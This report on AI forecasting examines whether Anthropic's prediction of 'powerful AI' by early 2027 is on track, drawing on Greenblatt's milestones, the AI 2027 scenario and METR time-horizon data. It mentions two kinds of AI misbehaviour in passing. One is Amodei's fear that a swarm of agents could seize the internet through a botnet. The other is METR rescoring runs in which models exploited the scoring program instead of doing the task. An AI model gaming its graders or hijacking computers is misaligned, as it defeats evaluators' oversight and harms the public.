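# Is AI Progress on Track for Powerful AI by Early 2027?

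## What did Anthropic forecast, and what would count as powerful AI?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that exceeds Nobel laureates in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of fast copies. Researchers elsewhere mostly talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. In March 2025 Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. As of 6 December 2026, that period has begun, and on the most generous reading of "early 2027" it ends in a little under seven months.

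In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider how a national security adviser would assess it. A government that expected this around 2027 would act very differently over the coming months from one that expected it in 2040.

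### The wording

The forecast goes back to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer, so its failure to arrive by a particular date would not refute his statement.

Five months later, in a March 2025 blog post, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The company attributed this forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei's claim there was much weaker. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out the mismatch in November 2025 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a long piece that tries to make the forecast checkable.

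The blog post summarized a longer document, the submission that Anthropic (2025) sent on 6 March to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan. In the submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The verb is weaker than the blog post's and the word "early" is missing, so a system that appeared in October 2027 would fit this forecast but be too late for the one in the blog post. Yet on the submission's first page, Anthropic also predicted without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means before 20 January 2029. Greenblatt takes that to imply roughly 80% confidence by then, and so probably a fairly high chance by mid-2027, though he grants that it would also be consistent with only a 25% chance by mid-2027.

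The blog post's version is the one to test, because it gives a date range and Amodei did not disown it when asked about it. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, reminded him that Anthropic had predicted such systems by late 2026 or early 2027, and asked how that fit with the company's fairly cautious spending on computing power. Amodei said the two were consistent. He restated the date as 2026, maybe 2027, and called it a hunch that could be off by a year or two. According to Greenblatt, Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in September 2025 that something like the forecast was still the company's view, though Greenblatt knew of nobody else at Anthropic with dates that short. "Anthropic's forecast" therefore means the company's official position and the view of at least two of its leaders, not necessarily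 the view of its staff.

### What Amodei has written since

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", but could also be considerably further out. Later in the essay, he saw a "decent chance" of it arriving within that time and a "very strong chance" of it arriving within the next few years. Fortune (2026) left out this uncertainty and reported the forecast as a prediction that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years.

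By June, Amodei (2026) had made the claim conditional, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if AI's scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer". Scaling laws describe how AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training, a pattern he says is more than a decade old.

The dates these phrases imply have moved later. One to two years from January 2026 is January 2027 to January 2028. A year or two from June 2026 is June 2027 to June 2028, and only the first month of that range falls inside the window. When Amodei wrote "as early as 2026" in October 2024, the earliest date was also a little over a year away. The earliest date has therefore stayed about a year away over twenty months. This is weak evidence because "a year or two" is a loose phrase, but by the middle of 2026 Amodei was no longer writing as if early 2027 were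 the middle of his range.

His autumn essays contain evidence both for and against the early date. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. That supports the early date, but he concluded that companies must slow down. He also feared that in six to twelve months a misbehaving swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such a swarm would not need to match a Nobel laureate in biology, so this warning is not a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

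On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it to improve later models.

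If a model starts pretraining in January, its developer has less than six months to finish training it and demonstrate its capabilities before July. This makes the forecast less likely to come true, but the effect is limited because Anthropic never specified who would build powerful AI, so a system from OpenAI or Google would also count. Anthropic could fairly blame the six-week delay if powerful AI arrives in August 2027, but not if it arrives in 2029.

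### The parts of the definition

Amodei's full description dates from *Machines of Loving Grace*, and he repeated it word for word in January 2026, so the target at least has stayed put. It has these parts:

- The system is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
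- It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, internet access. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them alone, asking for clarification when a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
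- Its developer can reuse the computers that trained it to run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate.

Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic's submission to the White House kept that phrase and most of the list, but left out the millions of copies and their speed, and described systems "matching or exceeding" Nobel laureates where Amodei had written "smarter than". These differences are small, but a system that only just equalled laureates and ran slowly in a few thousand copies might meet the submission's definition and not the essay's.

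Because the definition says "most", an AI could meet it despite one persistent weakness, but excelling in mathematics alone would not be enough. Amodei told Patel that he was very confident about verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and automatically, as with code that must pass tests. He had a "little bit of fundamental uncertainty" about other tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel. The definition includes writing novels. AI that did every checkable task but stalled on the rest would be impressive, but it would not be powerful AI.

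Greenblatt noticed an ambiguity in the part about autonomy. "Tasks that take weeks" might mean work that would take a skilled person weeks, or work on which the AI itself spends weeks. In one week, an AI working at 10 times human speed does what would take a person ten weeks, and at 100 times human speed it does what would take nearly two years. An AI could therefore easily meet the first definition and still fall far short of the second.

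### Greenblatt's three tests

Nobody can set an exam for "smarter than a Nobel laureate". Greenblatt asked instead what work such a system would be able to take over from people, given that it also runs fast and in great numbers. His answer, in the Redwood Research post, comes to three kinds of work:

1. AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Powerful AI could do all or virtually all of it, pushing AI forward without human help at least about as fast as human researchers would. People might still settle the occasional question of priorities. Greenblatt assumes a fixed supply of data and computing power, so the AI need not go out and gather measurements from the physical world.
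2. Remote scientific R&D. Take any one company or laboratory in most of the relevant fields and give the AI the background that it needs. It could then do virtually all the research work there that people can do from a computer. It need not do so for every company at once, because there may not be enough chips.
3. Remote white-collar work in general. The AI could take over the vast majority of such jobs, again not all simultaneously. Greenblatt guesses that there would be enough copies to cover more than a quarter of the remote office work in the United States, if the owners chose to use them that way and regulators allowed it.

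He would call the forecast clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot do any of these. This rule is more lenient than a strict reading of Amodei's definition. If a company had fully automated its AI research by June, the forecast would not count as clearly false, even if AI still lagged in biology and accountancy.

The tests are Greenblatt's inference, and he invited corrections. One objection is that Anthropic meant only the lower end of a range, with the *Machines of Loving Grace* description in the middle or at the top. Greenblatt rejects this because Anthropic's submission gives nearly the same description beside the date. Another objection is that a machine might be smarter than a Nobel laureate but lack the variety of minds in a whole research organisation, so it could do any single job but not replace a company. Greenblatt thinks this reading is a poor fit for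 a "country of geniuses", which seems right because a country contains many different people.

Amodei's own writing also supports the AI R&D test. In January 2026 he wrote that the feedback loop inside Anthropic might be only one to two years from the point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next, and he gave the same timeframe for powerful AI. Anyone who accepts his dates should therefore accept automated AI research as a sign of whether his forecast is on track.

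It is also the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. They will know whether the models are doing the research, and their employers have a strong incentive to hand it over as soon as the models can do it. In other industries, an AI might have the ability for months before anyone gave it the background knowledge and permissions it needed to show it.

### The cut-off, and models that nobody outside has seen

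Greenblatt interprets "early 2027" as the first third of the year, but charitably extends it to the first half. This report uses the later deadline, so the forecast fails if powerful AI does not exist by 1 July 2027.

Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would exist, not that customers would be able to buy it. A model running only inside a company's own data centre on 30 June 2027 would satisfy the forecast, so a defender could always suggest that a secret model exists somewhere. Greenblatt thinks this problem would be short-lived. He expects companies to release such systems, or something close to them, fairly soon after building them, and thinks credible evidence might come out in other ways even if they did not. Amodei was blunter in the interview with Patel, saying that if the country of geniuses existed, "everyone in Washington would know it".

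Outsiders have also gained a better view of Anthropic's work since Greenblatt wrote. In September 2026, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They are there to check safety practices and alignment rather than to judge forecasts, but with that access they would very likely notice if AI were running the laboratory.

Economic statistics cannot show by July whether the forecast was right. Amodei separates the technical arrival of powerful AI from its effects on society, which he thinks may take a few years longer. He told Patel that trillions of dollars in revenue might come one year, two years, or conceivably five years after the technology. Steady employment in June 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the forecast had failed. The separation is reasonable, but it also makes the forecast harder to disprove, so the forecast has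 to be judged by tests of what AI can do.

### A 25% chance or a 50% chance

Anthropic did not give a probability for its forecast. "We expect" suggests better than even odds, while "could emerge as soon as" suggests a substantial chance, perhaps one in four. Greenblatt uses about 50% as a working assumption.

Amodei came closest to giving a probability in February 2026, when Patel asked how soon an AI video editor would be as good as a human editor with six months in the job. Amodei replied that the country of geniuses could do it, and that his hunch was one to two years, maybe one to three, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing". He put the chance within ten years at 90% or higher. If the 50% covers the two years to February 2028, and the chance is the same every month, then the chance by 1 July 2027 is a bit under 40%. If it covers three years, the chance is a bit under 30%. Both figures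 are lower if the monthly chance rises over time, as it would with AI speeding up AI research. So by early 2026 Amodei's estimate for the window was probably closer to the weak reading than to "we expect".

How much would a miss count against Anthropic? Suppose a sceptic gave powerful AI by July 2027 a 5% chance, and compare that view with three things Anthropic might have meant. (The 5% is only for illustration.)

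| Chance Anthropic meant | How often a forecaster who is right about the odds still misses | A miss shifts the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of | A hit shifts the odds towards Anthropic by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 times in 4 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 time in 2 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 1 time in 10 | 9.5 | 18 |

The shift after a miss is the chance of a miss on the sceptic's view divided by the chance of a miss on Anthropic's. In the middle row, that is 95% divided by 50%, or 1.9. Someone who started at 50% on each view would still give Anthropic's view about a one in three chance after a miss, or 44% on the 25% reading. A miss would count heavily against Anthropic's view only if Anthropic had meant that a hit was nearly certain. A hit would be far more informative in every case, because the sceptic gave it only a 5% chance.

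Greenblatt also argues that a well-calibrated 50% forecast has a substantial chance of being wrong, so nobody should update too much on one failure alone. But he insists that the forecasters should admit the miss and revise their views.

Vague wording has already made one of Amodei's forecasts hard to judge. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt believed in November that this had not come true, though he called the situation complicated. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. Amodei had never specified whose code he meant, so he and Greenblatt could both defend their conclusions.

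How a forecast misses is more informative than whether it misses. If powerful AI arrives three months late, with research already largely automated by the deadline, the forecast was close to right, but if AI systems still can't reliably finish a week's work by then, it was based on a wrong picture of how AI develops. Distinguishing these cases requires predictions for the months before the deadline. As far as Greenblatt knew, by November 2025 Anthropic had published none for 2026 except the one about code, so he wrote a list of dated milestones on the company's behalf. Most are about three months apart, and the last is for March 2027.

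## What would AI have to do during 2026 for the early-2027 date to hold?

Greenblatt set his milestones by working backward. He supposed that powerful AI finishes training at the start of March 2027, and asked what AI would need to be able to do in February for that to be plausible, then in December, and so on back to October 2025.

Working backwards only makes sense if progress is fairly smooth. If one discovery could take AI from ordinary to Nobel level within a few weeks, AI could look unimpressive in December and the forecast could still come true in March, so evidence from 2026 would count for little. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic was not counting on such a jump. That seems fair, because the company based the forecast on "current research trajectories" in its submission to the White House, and Amodei usually argues from scaling laws.

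### Compressing *AI 2027*

Greenblatt borrowed the steps in between from *AI 2027*, a story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It narrates the coming years month by month, following an invented American company called OpenBrain whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. At publication, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Greenblatt therefore had to speed up a scenario that was already faster than their median forecasts.

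The scenario depends on AI doing more and more of the research that produces better AI. In the summary by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind it, an American company has just built a "superhuman coder" by April 2027, meaning roughly an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* puts a Superhuman AI Researcher (one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI) in August 2027, an AI vastly better than the best human researcher in November, and superintelligence in December. The gaps are short because the forecast assumes that each system speeds up work on the next. The forecasters guessed that people working without AI would need 19 years to get from August's system to November's, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. In the scenario, AI has made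 research 25 times faster by August and 250 times faster by November, which shortens the 19 years to a few months.

Greenblatt placed powerful AI about halfway between the Superhuman AI Researcher and an AI that can do any remote job, which is September 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario. He also judged that the real world in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario. *AI 2027* had AI research running about 1.25 times faster by then, and he thought the true figure was 1.1 or lower. October 2025 therefore corresponded to June 2025 in the scenario, 27 months before powerful AI. Anthropic's date left only 17 months, so the remaining progress had to happen in about 60% of the time it takes in the scenario.

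In the story, the superhuman coder comes six months before powerful AI. He shortened that gap by the same factor, to about three and a half months, which puts the superhuman coder in late 2026. He interpolated the earlier milestones, assuming progress speeds up, and admits he was "a bit opinionated" about the exact numbers.

If the timeline is compressed evenly, AI progress has to catch up with *AI 2027* by about May 2026, be about four months ahead of it by December, and be six months ahead by March 2027. If progress only kept pace with the scenario, powerful AI would arrive after Anthropic's date.

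Greenblatt used this source because he understood Amodei to expect a similar course of events, at least up to powerful AI, and because he thought the early date very likely required some loop in which AI speeds up AI research, whatever else Anthropic believed.

### The milestones

The timeline tracks two quantities. The first is the length of engineering task that AI completes more than half the time, with tasks randomly sampled from the engineering done inside an AI company. A task's length is the time it would take a decent human engineer who has the right skills but no special knowledge of the project. The second is how much AI speeds up research engineers, the people who write and run the software behind AI experiments. A speed-up of 3 means that AI is as valuable to the company as having all these engineers think, type and talk three times faster, including in meetings.

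| Date | Internal engineering task that AI usually completes | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (starting point) | 1.5 hours | 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | One day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering | – |
| February 2027 | AI fully automates AI R&D | – |
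| March 2027 | Powerful AI | – |
| Greenblatt's own expectation for December 2026 | Nearly a day | About 1.75 times |

In the rows for full automation, Greenblatt allows "virtually fully", so a few leftover human tasks would not spoil them.

He also described what each stage should look like from inside a company. In March 2026, engineers write very little code by hand and mostly manage AIs. More than half the time, an AI can improve the efficiency of software for training or running a model as much as an expert would in a few days. By June, AI usually succeeds at hard but self-contained jobs, such as writing production-ready software to run DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, on Amazon's Trainium chips. On checkable tasks of about half an hour, it is more reliable than most human engineers would be with a week.

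In September, AI completes 90% of tasks that would take an engineer a few weeks. It still fails at many tasks that only the best engineers can do in a week, and gaps in its skills make it fail at some quite small tasks, but it is good at noticing when it has failed. With a bit of management, it can do the job of a junior research engineer. In October or November, AI can usually complete huge, easily checked software projects from scratch. Greenblatt's example is rewriting the compiler for the programming language Rust in the language C, with similar performance, about 30 times faster than a small human team could. By February 2027, AI runs AI research by itself. It lags somewhat in other fields, but quickly comes to need less data to master them.

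On this timeline, task length would grow extremely fast. Assuming an eight-hour working day, it would rise from 1.5 hours in October 2025 to 8 hours in March 2026, doubling about every two months. It would then reach 80 hours by June, doubling in less than a month each time.

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than in the timeline, at least until AI greatly accelerated AI research, so he thought December 2026 would resemble the timeline's March 2026. His figures imply a doubling time of nearly six months for task length. That was a cautious extrapolation, given that he had estimated the doubling time on benchmark tasks at about 135 days for 2025 and 210 days over the longer run in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025).

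The speed-up column shows the same pattern once the numbers are rescaled. A speed-up of 1 means AI doesn't help at all, so AI Futures Project subtracts 1 and assumes the remainder grows exponentially. In the milestone timeline, the remainder grows from 0.3 to 4 in eleven months, doubling about every three months. In Greenblatt's own forecast, it grows from 0.3 to 0.75 in fourteen months, doubling only every ten or eleven months.

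For the timeline to hold, then, something had to bend the trend sharply upwards. Greenblatt considered several candidates in November 2025:

- AI might speed up AI research long before it automated engineering. He doubted that the effect would be large enough early enough, since even engineers working 10 times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster.
- Time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling easier than the last. For the date to hold, this effect would have had to arrive almost fully within the next two doublings.
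- Companies might learn to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) much better than before. He was sceptical of this too.
- AI agents had gone from almost useless at software engineering to fairly good in about a year and a half, so another year and a half might be enough to automate it. He had the most sympathy for this argument, partly because the trend he was extrapolating was itself so short.

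Partly because of the last argument, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than 10 times faster by the end of 2026.

### Converting benchmark results

Nobody outside an AI company can sample its internal engineering tasks. The nearest public measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes people with relevant expertise. The *AI 2027* team used METR's definition in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, but also required the AI to be at least as fast and cheap as a person.

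Greenblatt halves METR's benchmark horizon to estimate the length of internal company tasks a model can usually manage, so a model with a 16-hour horizon should usually manage tasks of about 8 hours, a working day. He expected AI to do substantially worse on real company work because it is messier than benchmark tasks, though companies can offset this by training models on their own code. By this rule, the March 2026 milestone corresponds to a METR horizon of 16 hours and the June milestone to 160 hours. When he wrote, METR's long-run trend pointed to 16 hours at the end of 2026, so he expected AI to manage nearly day-long tasks by then.

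The factor of one half is a guess based on about six months of models, and Greenblatt said it was pretty unclear how it would change. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the gap at "a factor of 2 or 3" and said it was not growing fast. With a factor of 3, a METR horizon of 16 hours translates into a little over 5 hours of internal work, and the June milestone needs 240 hours. This uncertainty is small compared with the differences between the rows of the table. He also foresaw a bigger problem, that METR might run out of hard enough tasks by the end of 2026. The conversion would then fail when the milestones were most demanding.

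### What Greenblatt said he would conclude

He wrote down in advance how he would react to different outcomes, starting from a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027.

If 2026 went as he expected, he would shift his forecast slightly later and noticeably lower his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2029. He would also become more confident that current methods would keep improving quickly and would produce powerful AI within 15 years, probably within 10. He thought Anthropic should treat this outcome as a dramatic refutation of its forecast, admit the mistake and give more weight to trends such as METR's.

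If the milestones held through June 2026, with engineers about 3 times faster and AI usually finishing multi-week tasks, he would shorten his timelines aggressively. He would expect engineers to be more than 10 times faster by the end of the year, and give a 20% chance of fully automated AI research before May 2027. But he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 only to about 15%, with a median at the start of 2031. He would therefore still think Anthropic was probably wrong, though Anthropic could become somewhat more confident.

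If progress is faster than he forecast but slower than the early-2027 timeline requires, he would move his date earlier and Anthropic would probably move its date later. If progress is slower than he forecast, both would move their dates later, Anthropic by more.

He has acted on these rules at least once. In the April 2026 post, he said recent models had beaten his expectations, and he nearly doubled his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%.

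### How good is the yardstick?

Anthropic never endorsed this timeline. Greenblatt treated it as roughly the middle of what the company should expect if it gave the early-2027 date at least a 50% chance. If Anthropic meant only 25%, the timeline describes one of its faster scenarios, and the company would have expected AI to miss most of the milestones. Anthropic might also think that powerful AI requires little extra work once AI has automated research engineering, a possibility Greenblatt acknowledges. In that case, much smaller speed-ups would be enough.

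March 2027 is also earlier than the 1 July deadline. Stretching the timeline evenly to end on that date moves the June milestone to late July 2026, the September milestone to mid-November, and the full automation of research engineering to early March 2027. A defender of the forecast can thus allow about eleven extra weeks for the September milestone. Allowing more time than that requires arguing that progress will speed up at the end even more steeply than Greenblatt assumed.

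The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, also revised its forecast. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published the month after Greenblatt's post, moved the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. The scenario's timeline still works as an account of what the early date requires, but the revision suggested at the time that those requirements were harder to meet.

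A late breakthrough is a more serious difficulty, as Greenblatt's own numbers show. He did not say how likely he thought AI was to meet the June milestones. If he put it at 10%, then the 15% chance he gave powerful AI by early 2027 in those cases accounts for 1.5 points of his overall 6%. The other 4.5 points must come from cases in which AI misses the milestones but powerful AI still arrives by early 2027, so a miss should have lowered his estimate only to 5%. If he put the milestones at 30%, a miss should have lowered it to about 2%. These figures are rough, and he says he had thought less about powerful AI than about automated research. Still, they fit his remark that powerful AI so soon would probably require an algorithmic breakthrough, because the milestones test whether AI is progressing smoothly toward the date, and missing them barely changes the chance of a sudden jump.

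That chance is small, though. Greenblatt thinks breakthroughs big enough to break the trend happen about once every ten years, at least in the automation of software engineering. At that rate, the chance of one in the seven months before July 2027 is about 6%, and it would then have to lead to powerful AI before the deadline. He also notes that the gains from large breakthroughs tend to come gradually, as researchers learn to use them.

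AI progress can be faster than forecast even when no one has identified a breakthrough. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that AI was probably making overall AI progress 1.7 times faster, based on a METR estimate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. A missed milestone in spring is therefore weaker evidence about the following spring than the smooth timeline suggests.

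The two columns of the table can also diverge, because neither measures quite what it seems to. Task length depends heavily on the kind of task. In April 2026 Greenblatt found that horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas were around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of 4, and called this a key thing he had got wrong. On such tasks an AI can write its own tests and keep fixing its work until it passes them. Most AI research isn't like that, since checking a result may take an expensive experiment, and choosing the experiment takes judgement. The Rust compiler milestone is the weakest item on the list because it is one of these easily checked software tasks, so AI could reach it early while remaining well short of doing a junior engineer's job.

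Speed-up is also hard to pin down because people use the word for several things. A company might ask how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, but some of that work was worth doing only because AI made it quick. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated that the speed-up of research engineers, in the sense his milestones use, was about 1.75 times. The amount of code written is an even worse measure, since METR (2026) calculated that researchers could produce eight times as much code while being only 2.75 times more productive. A reported figure counts towards the milestones only if it measures how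 much faster the engineers effectively work.

### Other statements about 2026

In the second part of his March 2025 forecast about code, Amodei said AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months, or by March 2026. AI could write that much of the code without much else changing. As Redwood Research pointed out, Anthropic's staff reported in 2025 that Claude sped them up by only 20–40%, although it was probably already writing most of the code they kept.

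In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was planning around automated AI research by March 2028, and warned that its dates might be quite wrong. In the milestone timeline, AI reaches that point in February 2027, thirteen months sooner. OpenAI's plan was ambitious by most standards, but a company that met it on time would still be far too late for Anthropic's date.

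## How fast is the length of tasks AI agents can finish growing?

By November 2026, the best public AI models could finish about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person roughly a working week, and the length of tasks they could finish this reliably was doubling about every 3.6 months. This is further than Greenblatt expected by the end of 2026, but well behind his milestone timeline. If the trend continues, AI will reach the timeline's June 2026 milestone in the first half of 2027, when powerful AI itself is due.

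Both figures come from METR's time-horizon measurements, and both are less exact than they sound.

### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026). METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two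 hours long.

Then the AI models get the same instructions and tools. METR runs each model six times on every task, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, to each model's success rate against the logarithm of human time:

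chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability p, which METR (2026) writes as:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the 50% horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

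In August 2025, for example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about 5.5 times the second, which makes β roughly 0.8. With these values, the curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of finishing a task that takes a person ten minutes and a 26% chance of finishing one that takes eight hours.

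The time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it would take a person. It is often mistaken for the length of time an AI can work by itself, but the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

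AI agents might succeed less often on longer tasks because they make mistakes at a steady rate per hour of work, or because longer tasks are more likely to contain a step they can't do at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's run data, concludes that explanations of this kind can't be distinguished using the horizon curve, only by running the same task repeatedly. Extending the trend by a factor of ten is risky when its cause is unknown.

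### From seven months to under four

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* first reported in March 2025 that the length of tasks AI agents could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. METR treated task length as a useful gauge of progress because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps.

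In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend after enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The result depends heavily on where the trend line starts:

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days (2.9 months) |

Growth gets faster down each column. In the rows for 2023 and 2024, it is also faster on the new suite than on the old one, but that difference doesn't reflect faster AI progress, because both columns cover the same period and mostly the same models. On the new tasks, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new suite's 131-day figure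 also has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, so the old suite's 165 days is just outside it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months.

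That is faster growth than January's 4.3-month doubling time, but slightly slower than the 2.9 months METR got from models since 2024. The safest reading is that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year since some time in 2024, with no clear speedup or slowdown in 2026.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, also put growth at ten times a year, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and could not keep doing so once it took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. The November figure shows no clear sign of a slowdown, though the prediction has another year to run.

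The fast trend may also apply mainly to work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. The research group Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in AI capabilities generally and found one on three metrics, all concentrated in those two fields. A computer can also check the answers to most of METR's timed tasks. Models did much worse on the tasks in the November update that called for judgement.

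### How long a task can the newest models finish?

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
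| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | About a working week | – |

The first five rows are METR's January estimates. In March, METR removed a penalty term it had mistakenly included in its curve-fitting, so its current figures for those models differ somewhat. GPT-5 is listed at 3 hours 34 minutes, up from its original score of 2 hours 17 minutes, mostly because the tasks changed.

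The intervals widen sharply from Opus 4.6 onwards because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Once a model solves most of the suite, whether its horizon comes out at 10 hours or 50 depends on a few of these long tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview to its results page in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

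The November suite was meant to fix this. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour figure comes from that suite, again by way of Faisal and The Information. It is a round number with no uncertainty range. Because it also comes from a different set of tasks than Mythos Preview's 16 hours, the difference between the two figures is a poor guide to how fast AI improved between those models.

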